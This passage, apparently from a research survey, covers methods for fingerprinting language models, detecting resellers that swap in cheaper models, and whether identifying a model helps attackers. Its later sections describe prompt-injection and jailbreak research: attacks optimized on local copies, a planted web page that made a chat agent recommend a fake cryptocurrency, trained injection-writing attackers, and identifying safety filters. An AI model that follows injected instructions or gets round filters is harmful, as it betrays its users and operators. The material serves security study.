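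This was a preliminary experiment with one original model, but it shows that a small change in fingerprint can accompany a large change in safety. The abliterated model answered most questions much like the original but differed on the harmful requests that a safety team would care about most. UltraMedical kept its refusals and looked more like a different model. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a heavily retrained model should count as new. That makes sense for predicting behavior, but a developer enforcing a license would still want to trace UltraMedical to Llama. A customer who had paid for the original would want to know if any of the five had replaced it.

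AdaptPrint can sometimes trace a derivative to its source. Li and colleagues tested it on two other derivatives of the same Llama model, each under six sampling settings, with the original among the candidates. AdaptPrint ranked the original first in 8 of the 12 cases and in the top five in 11.

Finding a derivative's immediate parent is harder if the list of candidates also contains the parent's relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested methods on 22 derivatives with documented parents, giving each method up to 19 candidates. LLMmap picked the right parent for 5 of the 22, ZeroPrint for 7 and MET for 14. MET had done worse than guessing in Li and colleagues' comparison, so the ranking of these tools evidently depends on the task and on who sets it up. The task also differs from LLMPrint's, since Hu and colleagues asked only whether a suspect model came from one particular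 original.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, BReF, found all 22 parents, but it needs more than text. It asks multiple-choice questions and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. It then alters each question in 13 ways, such as changing its format, and records how each probability changes:

r = log p(altered) − log p(original)

BReF selects the 25 questions on which the two models' probabilities moved most and checks whether those probabilities moved in the same directions. Collecting the data takes about 13,600 inputs per model, and many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities.

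Accuracy at identifying a model's family is a poor guide to accuracy at identifying its parent. A variant of BReF that used 25 randomly chosen questions distinguished true parents from models of other families almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.98, but it picked the right parent for only about 18 of the 22 derivatives. A parent's close relatives can be almost as similar to the derivative as the parent is, so a method has to measure small differences accurately to rank them.

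### A clue from the bill

Many APIs report how many tokens each request contained. Model developers split text into tokens differently, so these counts might reveal a model's family without anyone analyzing its answers. Chen (2026) tested this idea unusually strictly in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*.

Chen sent 30 texts, including English, Chinese, computer code and emoji, to pairs of models. For each text i, Chen subtracted one model's token count from the other's to get a difference dᵢ. If both services divide text in the same way, the difference should be constant, because a hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens every time. The score is the share of the n usable texts that have the most common difference, m:

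s = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ = m]

The term 1[dᵢ = m] equals one if the difference is m and zero otherwise. If one service counts exactly 12 tokens more than the other on 27 of the 30 texts, the score is 0.9.

In the first 12 pairs, the six from the same family scored at least 0.79 and the six from different families at most 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before testing 12 new pairs. Only six of the new pairs gave a usable result (50% coverage), because some services limited the number of requests, left out the token counts or were unavailable under the account's data policy. Among those six, the test correctly rejected both different-family pairs but recognized only two of the four same-family pairs, so its sensitivity (the share of true matches it finds) was 50%. With so few same-family pairs, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%.

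One of the two missed pairs was the dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. The same two models had scored 0.79 in the first round under their undated names. Any threshold that separated the first 12 pairs perfectly would have missed the dated releases. The counts depend on the software a service uses to divide text and package requests, which can differ between related models. A high score is therefore good evidence that two services share that software, but a low score does not rule out a common family.

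The method looked perfect after Chen's first round, but not after later ones. AdaptPrint's way of recognizing a model that is not on its list may also look more reliable than it is. It rejects its best match unless that match scores higher than the second-best by a set margin. Li and colleagues recommend margins that worked well on their own test cases, but they did not try them on a fresh set.

### Identifying a chatbot from ordinary conversation

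An investigator talking to a scam chatbot may want to avoid odd questions because a person could be watching. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) instead had a "detective" model hold ordinary conversations on subjects such as returning a faulty appliance or joining a hiking trip. They combined six models with 40 system prompts and collected 240,000 transcripts.

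A simple classifier then identified the model from its choice of words, character sequences and habits such as punctuation. It was right 98% of the time, and it distinguished the smaller and larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy. However, it had only six models to choose from. White and colleagues also split a single collection of conversations into training and test sets, whereas Pasquini and colleagues reserved whole system prompts for testing. The classifier had probably trained on conversations with the same system prompts it was tested on, which would make the task easier.

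System prompts were harder to identify. A classifier choosing between two possible prompts was right 91% of the time on average, but accuracy fell below 80% when one prompt was a paraphrase of the other. The approach also needs about 1,000 labeled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which is impractical if scammers keep changing their instructions.

White and colleagues therefore trained a second system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. It reads both transcripts together and needs no earlier examples from either agent. They tested it on five system prompts that were not in its training data. Both agents in each pair used the same model, so any difference had to come from the hidden prompt. The system had an AUC of 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent.

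White and colleagues also tested the system on 250 conversations with five airlines' real assistants. It could often tell whether two conversations came from the same airline, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93 depending on how much text it used. They had removed the airlines' names, changed the destinations and dropped the opening messages so that the system could not rely on those clues. The remaining differences could have come from the model, the system prompt or another part of the assistant.

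The other real test used conversations between simulated victims and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The system had to decide whether two conversations came from the same account. Scammers often reuse whole messages, and when White and colleagues removed the repeats, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.81. That could still help investigators link scams that share no obvious script, but the test does not identify the model, and the account labels do not show whether a model or a person was writing. White and colleagues did not know which models the airlines and scammers used, so they could not check whether their 98% accuracy carried over to real services.

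### What a positive result is worth

The reliability of a match also depends on how common the target model is. Suppose an attacker is searching 10,000 applications for a model that 2% of them use. The attacker's test has 95% sensitivity and wrongly reports a match for 5% of the other applications. It correctly flags 190 of the 200 applications that use the model, but also flags 490 of the 9,800 that do not. Only 190 of the 680 matches, or about 28%, are correct.

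In general, if π is the share of applications that use the target, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the share of positive results that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If 40% of applications used the model, 93% of the same test's positive results would be correct. For the rare model, reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share from 28% to 66%, while perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 29%.

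An overall accuracy such as AdaptPrint's 80.6% is not enough for this calculation, because it does not show how often the tool wrongly names the model of interest. White and colleagues report the rates needed for matching conversations. At a threshold that gives about 1% false matches, their system recognizes 23% of true matches from one pair of conversations and 90% from 50 conversations per agent. If 2% of the pairs an investigator checks are true matches, about 32% of the reported matches would be correct with one pair of conversations and 66% with 50 per agent. The paper also gives less favorable rates for 50 conversations, 76% of true matches with 7.3% false ones, and at those rates only 18% of the reported matches would be correct.

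A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 10,000 applications, two independent tests with the same error rates would both flag about 205 applications, and 88% of those would use the target model. Repeating the first test may help much less, because a close relative that it mistook for the target will probably give similar answers again.

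## Can customers detect that a provider has changed the model?

A customer needs a trusted reference to check a provider's claim. Someone buying from a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API. If the developer has published the weights, the customer can run a copy for comparison. To find out whether a service has changed over time, the customer can compare its current answers with those it gave last month.

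### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model's answers vary, the customer collects many answers from the service and many from the reference, then asks whether both sets could plausibly have come from one distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models. They measured the difference between the two sets with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

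MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the reference's distribution and Q is the service's. The answers x and x′ come from P, y and y′ come from Q, and E means the average. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

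Suppose a customer asks for a random digit. The genuine model answers 7 in 60% of cases and a substitute in 30%. If we count all other answers as "not 7" and let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, two answers from the genuine model match 52% of the time, two from the substitute 58%, and one from each 46%. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. They also had to allow for chance, since two samples from one model will differ a little. One way is to pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new sets and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference. It will wrongly flag an unchanged model about one time in twenty.

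In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations of each. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models. It nearly always detected when a different model had replaced the original, but it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

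Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model at one provider. Nine companies ran these endpoints, which offered four of Meta's Llama models. The researchers counted both full-precision and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights as genuine, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose endpoints all passed.

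Asking the same question ten times may look suspicious, and a provider that noticed could send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks each question only once, using questions from real ChatGPT conversations. The customer sends a question to the service and has a local copy of the genuine model answer it 100 times. A program then scores all 101 answers by how unexpected their tokens are. At each step, the local copy ranks every possible next token by probability, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

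The program next works out where the service's score falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1. It does this for 100 questions. If the service runs the genuine model, the fractions should spread evenly, whereas another model's fractions will tend to bunch up. A standard formula measures the unevenness:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

Here n is the number of questions and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest fraction. The formula compares each r₍ᵢ₎ with the value it would have if the fractions were evenly spaced.

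*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying how providers run models, points out that the rank-based test needs token probabilities from the reference model, while Gao and colleagues' test needs only text from the reference model and the provider's model. The rank-based test therefore works for Llama but not for a model whose weights are secret, such as Claude.

Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on quantized models, averaging the detection rate over every possible share of diverted requests. For Google's Gemma-2-9B with its weights stored in 4 bits, the rank-based test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21%. For the 8-bit version, both averaged about 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce at the tests' 5% false-alarm rate.

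Zhu and colleagues also found that a trivial difference can distort the MMD test's results. The test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, so the characters no longer lined up with the reference's. When they put the space back, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

### When only some requests go to another model

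A provider can save money and lower the risk of detection by diverting only some requests. If it sends a share ε of them to a substitute with distribution R, the customer receives answers from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

To see how much harder this makes the test, return to the random digit. If the reference answers 7 with probability p and the service does so with probability q, the customer needs roughly this many answers from each side:

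n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Suppose the original model answers "7" to a prompt 60% of the time and a replacement does so 30% of the time. To detect the switch with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a customer needs about 40 answers each from the original model and the current service. If the provider diverts only one request in ten to the replacement, the service answers "7" 57% of the time. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 3, and the customer now needs about 4,200 answers from each, because a gap one-tenth as large requires roughly 100 times as many answers.

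The customer can do much better with an answer that the genuine model almost never gives. Suppose the substitute gives such an answer half the time and the provider diverts one request in ten to the substitute. The answer will then appear in 5% of responses, and 32 requests will have an 80% chance of producing it at least once. Halving the diverted share would only double the number of requests needed, rather than roughly quadruple it as in the first example. However, the genuine model must give this answer less than about once in 640 requests. Otherwise, a customer who treats a single appearance as proof will wrongly accuse more than 5% of honest providers.

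Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built a tool called IRIS that looks for such answers. It requests random digits, coin flips and strings, and a classifier trained on known models judges how likely each reply is to have come from the genuine one. IRIS counts the unlikely replies, which the paper calls "tells". If tells make up a share a of the genuine model's replies, b of the substitute's and f of the service's, the diverted share is approximately

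ε ≈ (f − a) / (b − a)

For example, suppose 5% of the genuine model's replies are tells, compared with 65% of the substitute's. If 23% of the service's replies are tells, the provider is sending about 30% of requests to the substitute.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated diversion by mixing real replies from 17 commercial models. When 30% of the replies came from a substitute, their tool detected the diversion 85% of the time on average using 80 requests, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible model pairs, many of them closely related, because their replies were too hard to tell apart. A provider might well substitute a smaller, cheaper model from the same family, so detection could be less reliable in practice. When the tool had already encountered the substitute, its estimate of the diverted share was typically within about four percentage points of the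 true value.

### Tests that allow for a different system prompt

A provider can serve the right model and still fail a test because it has added a system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran five models with no system prompt as the reference, then compared each with itself under three prompts: a single space, a statement that the model was a helpful assistant, and a longer customer-service prompt. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five that used only a space. The rank-based test was wrong in 8 of the 15.

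Wang and colleagues used token counts to check 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. They found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden system prompt.

Their own method, AgentProv, examines which tools a model chooses and ignores the wording of its answers. Each of its 20 tasks offers several equally suitable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. The program shuffles the order of the tools, gives the model each task 50 times and counts its choices. It then compares the counts with the reference's, using the MMD with exact matching as in the random-digit example. The method also works for services that return only the model's tool choice.

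AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and wrongly reported a difference in 1 of 15 system-prompt comparisons. It is less reliable when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. It failed to detect GPT-4o-mini answering half of the requests meant for GPT-4o in one test, and GPT-5.4-mini answering 60% of those meant for GPT-5.4 in another. An audit takes 1,000 requests, which together typically cost less than a dollar.

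*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts instead. Most models know the common facts, and a model's answers about extremely obscure ones are mostly guesses that change from one attempt to the next. The test uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The answer doesn't have to be right, because the test checks only whether the service agrees with the reference. In an experiment with four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

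To build a test, KBF has the reference model propose obscure numerical facts and keeps those the model repeats under different settings. It then asks the model all the questions again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 1.3% of 224 questions. Since that rate could be low by luck, KBF uses a cautious upper estimate, about 4.4% here. The test would report a difference only if a service disagreed with the reference on at least 16 of the 224 questions, or about 7%.

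KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Once the questions are ready, checking even an expensive model such as GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes training a cheap model to pass known tests. Auditors can make this harder for a provider by cheaply generating new questions.

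Fang and colleagues studied partial substitution, in which a provider diverts only some requests to a different model. They asked every question twice and simulated the diversion from the stored answers. The detection rate reached 95% once the provider diverted between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, or between 22% and 55% to a model of similar quality.

Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with earlier methods on services with different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. The table sets their results beside those from Wang and colleagues' system-prompt experiment:

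| Method | False alarms, Wang and colleagues | False alarms, Fang and colleagues | Substitutions caught, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 10 of 15 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Rank-based test | 8 of 15 | not tested | not tested |
| LLMmap | 3 of 15 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | not tested | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| IRIS | not tested | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 | not tested | not tested |
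| KBF | not tested | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

In both studies, the inventors' own method did best, and nobody has yet compared AgentProv with KBF. The two teams agree about MET. It caught every substitution in Fang and colleagues' comparison, but it also flagged almost every genuine model, so the customer could learn very little from its verdict. MET is more useful when the customer controls the system prompt on both sides and can be confident the provider has added nothing.

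Real services are harder to judge because providers rarely reveal what they run. On nine OpenRouter endpoints, MET reported a difference at eight and AgentProv at two. Five of the nine showed signs of a hidden system prompt, which may explain much of the disagreement, but Wang and colleagues could not check which results were correct.

### What audits of resellers have found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used LLMmap to test 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. In four of those 11, the answers most resembled those of another developer's model. GPT-5 from two of the resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

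The other seven matched the right developer but a different model. In one case, a customer who had ordered GPT-5-mini seemed to be getting GPT-5, which costs more, so a dishonest seller would have little reason to make that switch. LLMmap often confuses related models, so some of these seven may be errors.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 offerings would fail by mistake on average. But Fang and colleagues got false alarms from LLMmap for 5 of 16 genuine models, even without changing the system prompt, so the true rate may be higher.

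A reseller can also pass an identity check and still provide a much worse service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The researchers could not determine why.

Benchmark scores alone can miss a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. Only a harder mathematics test separated them clearly, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. A careful customer would therefore check both the model's identity and its performance on the customer's own tasks.

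Fang and colleagues used KBF to audit 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12. Ten of these were Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. Seven of the platforms sold both models at a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the low-priced Opus on five platforms and the higher-priced Opus on one. It flagged the low-priced Sonnet on two and the higher-priced Sonnet on one. This is consistent with some sellers substituting cheaper models to cut costs, but the low-priced services could also differ in another way, such as having a long hidden system prompt.

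### Innocent reasons for a positive result

Two honest providers can run the same model and still give measurably different answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers hosting the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level software that carries out the calculations. Customers can fairly complain about quantization if they paid for full precision, but not if the model was advertised as 8-bit.

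A less sensitive test avoids these false alarms but may miss a quantized model that the customer would object to. KBF's normal test flagged none of nine endpoints that served quantized versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A finer, question-by-question comparison detected differences at three of the five GLM providers and one of the four DeepSeek providers. Customers therefore have to decide in advance whether to test for any change or only for a different model.

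A model update can make an honest reseller look dishonest if the reference is out of date. Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models against answers from March 2026, and all 16 still matched after seven weeks. By the ninth week, one of Alibaba's Qwen models had changed enough that it no longer matched, and they saw the same change on the official API. In September, GLM-5's answers differed from its March answers on 16.5% of questions, up from 4.2%. Customers can reduce this risk by querying the service and the reference at about the same time, and by requesting a dated version of the model where the developer offers one.

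A provider may also use a second model openly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A customer whose test questions triggered those safeguards would correctly conclude that another model had answered, but this would not be fraud. Sending the same questions to Anthropic's own API should show whether a reseller had made any further changes. A request for a random digit is unlikely to trigger a safeguard, so a security researcher could run IRIS, find nothing unusual, and still have many real requests answered by the weaker model.

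## Does knowing the model reveal which attacks will work?

Papers on fingerprinting often assume that an attacker who identifies a model also learns how to attack it. Li and colleagues, for example, argue that hiding a model's name offers limited protection, because an attacker who infers the name can tailor an attack to that model's weaknesses. This argument holds only if tailored attacks work noticeably better than attacks prepared for another model, and if the service behaves like the copy the attacker practiced on.

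### Practicing away from the target

Finding a working attack can take hundreds of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave 16 cooperating agents up to 320 attempts per scenario to find text that would make a model use an unrelated tool. A company might well notice someone sending its chatbot 320 strange messages. An attacker who knows which model the chatbot uses can make those attempts on a downloaded copy or through the developer's API, which Pasquini and colleagues say typically doesn't limit the number of prompts. The chatbot then receives only the questions used to identify the model and the finished attack.

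A private copy may also let the attacker read reasoning that the service hides. When Kurakin and colleagues gave an attacking model access to its target's reasoning, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 39% of scenarios rather than 27%, and against Gemini 4 Argon in 8% rather than none. For two older Gemini models, the gain was only two percentage points.

Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated the full sequence, from fingerprinting to attack, on HuggingChat, an open-source chat application that can search the web. They ran the application on their own machines with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a randomly chosen system prompt. LLMmap, which was right about 95% of the time in its closed-set tests, ranked the correct model first. The researchers then optimized a prompt injection on a local copy of Phi-3-mini and placed the injection in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved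 the page, the model followed the injected instruction and recommended a made-up cryptocurrency.

This shows the approach can work, but one simulated case gives no success rate. Pasquini and colleagues did not try a generic injection on the same application, so the demonstration doesn't show that identifying the model helped. Phi-3-mini is also a small model from 2024, and Kurakin and colleagues cite later research that found this type of optimization, which relies on the model's internal calculations, less effective on larger and newer models.

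### How much models differ

Models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply didn't reveal it. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. They saw the models under random pseudonyms, so a model's reputation should not have affected how hard they tried.

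Knowing only a model's family may not help much. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker found a working injection within 150 attempts in 97% of scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 66% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Whether an attack works also depends on its type. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents. The average success rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of injection succeeded against Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often than the 10.7% average.

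Closely related models can have different weak points. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried to jailbreak three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated methods. The overall success rates were 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 failed most often on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), where the other two almost never failed. Fable 5.1 failed most often on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for part of its higher overall rate. Even so, an attacker who mistook one of these models for another could easily choose the wrong approach.

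### Attacks that work on many models

Identifying the model helps an attacker little if the same attack works on every model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

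*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025, unrelated to Gubri and colleagues' TRAP method) found the same asymmetry in web agents. On average, 82.5% of the tasks hijacked on GPT-5 could also be hijacked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those hijacked on DeepSeek-R1.

An attacker could therefore skip identification, develop an attack against the most resistant model available, and use it on everything, but developing that attack would take more effort. At the competition's success rates, a successful attack took about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone with a single target would save a lot of work by learning that it ran Gemini, while someone attacking thousands of services could spread the effort of the harder attack across them. One template from the competition, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the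 41 scenarios and on nine models. These results may overstate how well attacks transfer unchanged, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another.

Attacks often transfer well between related models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyzed 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in an earlier competition, found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreaks never transferred poorly between models with very similar internal representations. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks. If fingerprinting points to a close relative of the real model, the attacker may therefore still have a useful model to practice on, despite the differences Franco found.

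### What tailoring adds

An attacker who can't identify the target could still use an attack developed on another model, so the value of identification should be measured by comparing a tailored attack with one of those. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever the target carried out the injected task.

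The attacking model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it needs some of each. If every attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a batch of K attempts contains both is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in a batch of ten is 65% when s is 10%, but only 1% when s is 0.1%. The untrained attacker never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra, and its success rate was still zero after training directly on that model. Yin and colleagues had to train it on two easier models first, GPT-5-nano and then GPT-5.6-Luna, before training on Terra brought it to 18.3% per attempt. Knowing the target and having unlimited access to it was not enough without this earlier training.

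They then used this attacker on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which it had never encountered, and compared it with a version trained further on Muse-Spark-1.2 itself. They also tried both on the next release, 1.3:

| Attack | Muse-Spark-1.2, one attempt | Muse-Spark-1.2, ten attempts | Muse-Spark-1.3, one attempt | Muse-Spark-1.3, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic template | 0% | not reported | 0% | not reported |
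| Attacker trained on GPT models | 14.2% | 35.5% | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| Same attacker, trained further on Muse-Spark-1.2 | 61.9% | 82.3% | 45.4% | 73.9% |

The tailored attacker succeeded more often in one attempt than the other did in ten, a large advantage for someone trying to avoid notice. Most of the gain carried over to version 1.3, so confusing the two versions would not have reduced the attacker's success rate much.

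Some of the improvement may have come from extra training in general. Giving a second attacker the same amount of extra training on a different model would have settled this, but Yin and colleagues did not do so. Their earlier results suggest the general effect is modest, since additional training on Terra raised success against Luna only from 66.3% to 69.6%. However, that attacker had already trained on Luna and had less room to improve.

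Even imperfect identification could be valuable. Suppose an attacker has a tailored attack for every likely model, which succeeds with probability a on the right model and b on the wrong one. If the fingerprint is right with probability p, the overall success rate is

pa + (1 − p)b

The one-attempt results for Muse-Spark-1.2 give a = 61.9% and b = 14.2%. LLMmap's accuracy in Li and colleagues' comparison with 12 candidates gives p = 57.4%. With these values, the attacker would succeed about 42% of the time, about three times as often as without tailoring. The advantage is much smaller when the target is weak. Without further training, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 95.4% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-flash, compared with 21.8% against Gemini-3.6-flash.

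Kurakin and colleagues' results also suggest that practice on the target helps most. Their attackers could draw on a written collection of strategies. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios without the collection and 66% with strategies learned on an older Gemini. When it started with an empty collection and added whatever worked on the target, it succeeded in 95%. A weaker attacker succeeded in 9%, 27% and 39% of scenarios under the same three conditions.

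### One model, different protection

Anything an operator adds to a model can change the result of an attack. Kurakin and colleagues used the same attacking model, GLM-5.3, against Gemini 3.6 Flash in two experiments. In one, they switched off Google's external defenses, allowed 150 attempts and chose harmless goals, and the attacks succeeded in 89% of scenarios. In the other, they left the defenses on, allowed 25 attempts and used a different set of tasks, and the attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the defenses contributed, but someone who knew only the model's name could not have predicted either figure.

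Whether an attack works also depends on the agent's job. In the competition, 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it was operating a computer through screenshots, compared with 8.9% when it was calling tools directly.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is open only to vetted organizations. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A fingerprint based on random digits or coin flips would probably not distinguish the two, but a request for help with a cyberattack might, and that is the difference that matters to someone seeking such help. Both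 might be equally vulnerable to an injection that tells an agent to forward an email, since it involves neither cybersecurity nor biology.

Safeguards can also change which model answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model. Anthropic said that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Ordinary probes would therefore point to Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 might answer LLMmap's question about building a bomb. An attacker who tailored a cybersecurity request to Fable 5 could end up sending it to Opus 4.8.

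### Recognizing the filter

Many operators use a separate filter, or guardrail, to check messages going into or out of the model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, showed that outsiders can sometimes identify this filter too. Their tool, AP-Test, uses a service's refusals to test for a particular known filter.

Yang and colleagues tested AP-Test on four open filters, WildGuard and three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. They built 11 simulated agents on Llama 3.1 and 11 on GPT-4o, each with a different filter or none. AP-Test correctly determined which of the four filters, if any, each agent used, both when the filters checked users' messages and when they checked the model's answers. It also made no mistakes on 36 agents with various combinations of input and output filters.

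AP-Test also recognizes filters derived from the one it tests for. It gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 and reports a match above 0.5. In the test for Llama Guard on incoming messages, two filters that another team had developed from it scored 1.00 and 0.81. AP-Test can therefore reveal a filter's origin, but it may not distinguish the original from a modified version. Some scores were also close to the threshold, such as the 0.44 for an agent with Llama Guard 3 in the test for Llama Guard 2 on outgoing messages.

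The study did not try to identify rule-based filters, companies' private filters, or general-purpose models instructed to act as moderators. AP-Test would therefore be of little use against a service such as Fable, whose developer runs its own safeguards. Identifying a filter also does not show whether a given attack would get past it, particularly if the operator has trained the filter further.

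### Testing the service itself

An attacker can try an attack, or a harmless version of it, on the service instead of inferring its weaknesses from the model's name. A successful attack shows that the whole service, including its filters and system prompt, failed at least once under those conditions. A fingerprint can't show this, but it may need only a few harmless questions, and it identifies the model to practice on.

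Direct tests can quickly reveal protection that a model's name does not. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time on a certain model, but half of the services running that model have a filter that always blocks it. An attacker who has identified the model can expect a 30% chance of success on the first attempt. If three independent attempts fail, the chance that the service has no filter falls from 50% to 6%:

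0.4³ / (0.4³ + 1) ≈ 0.06

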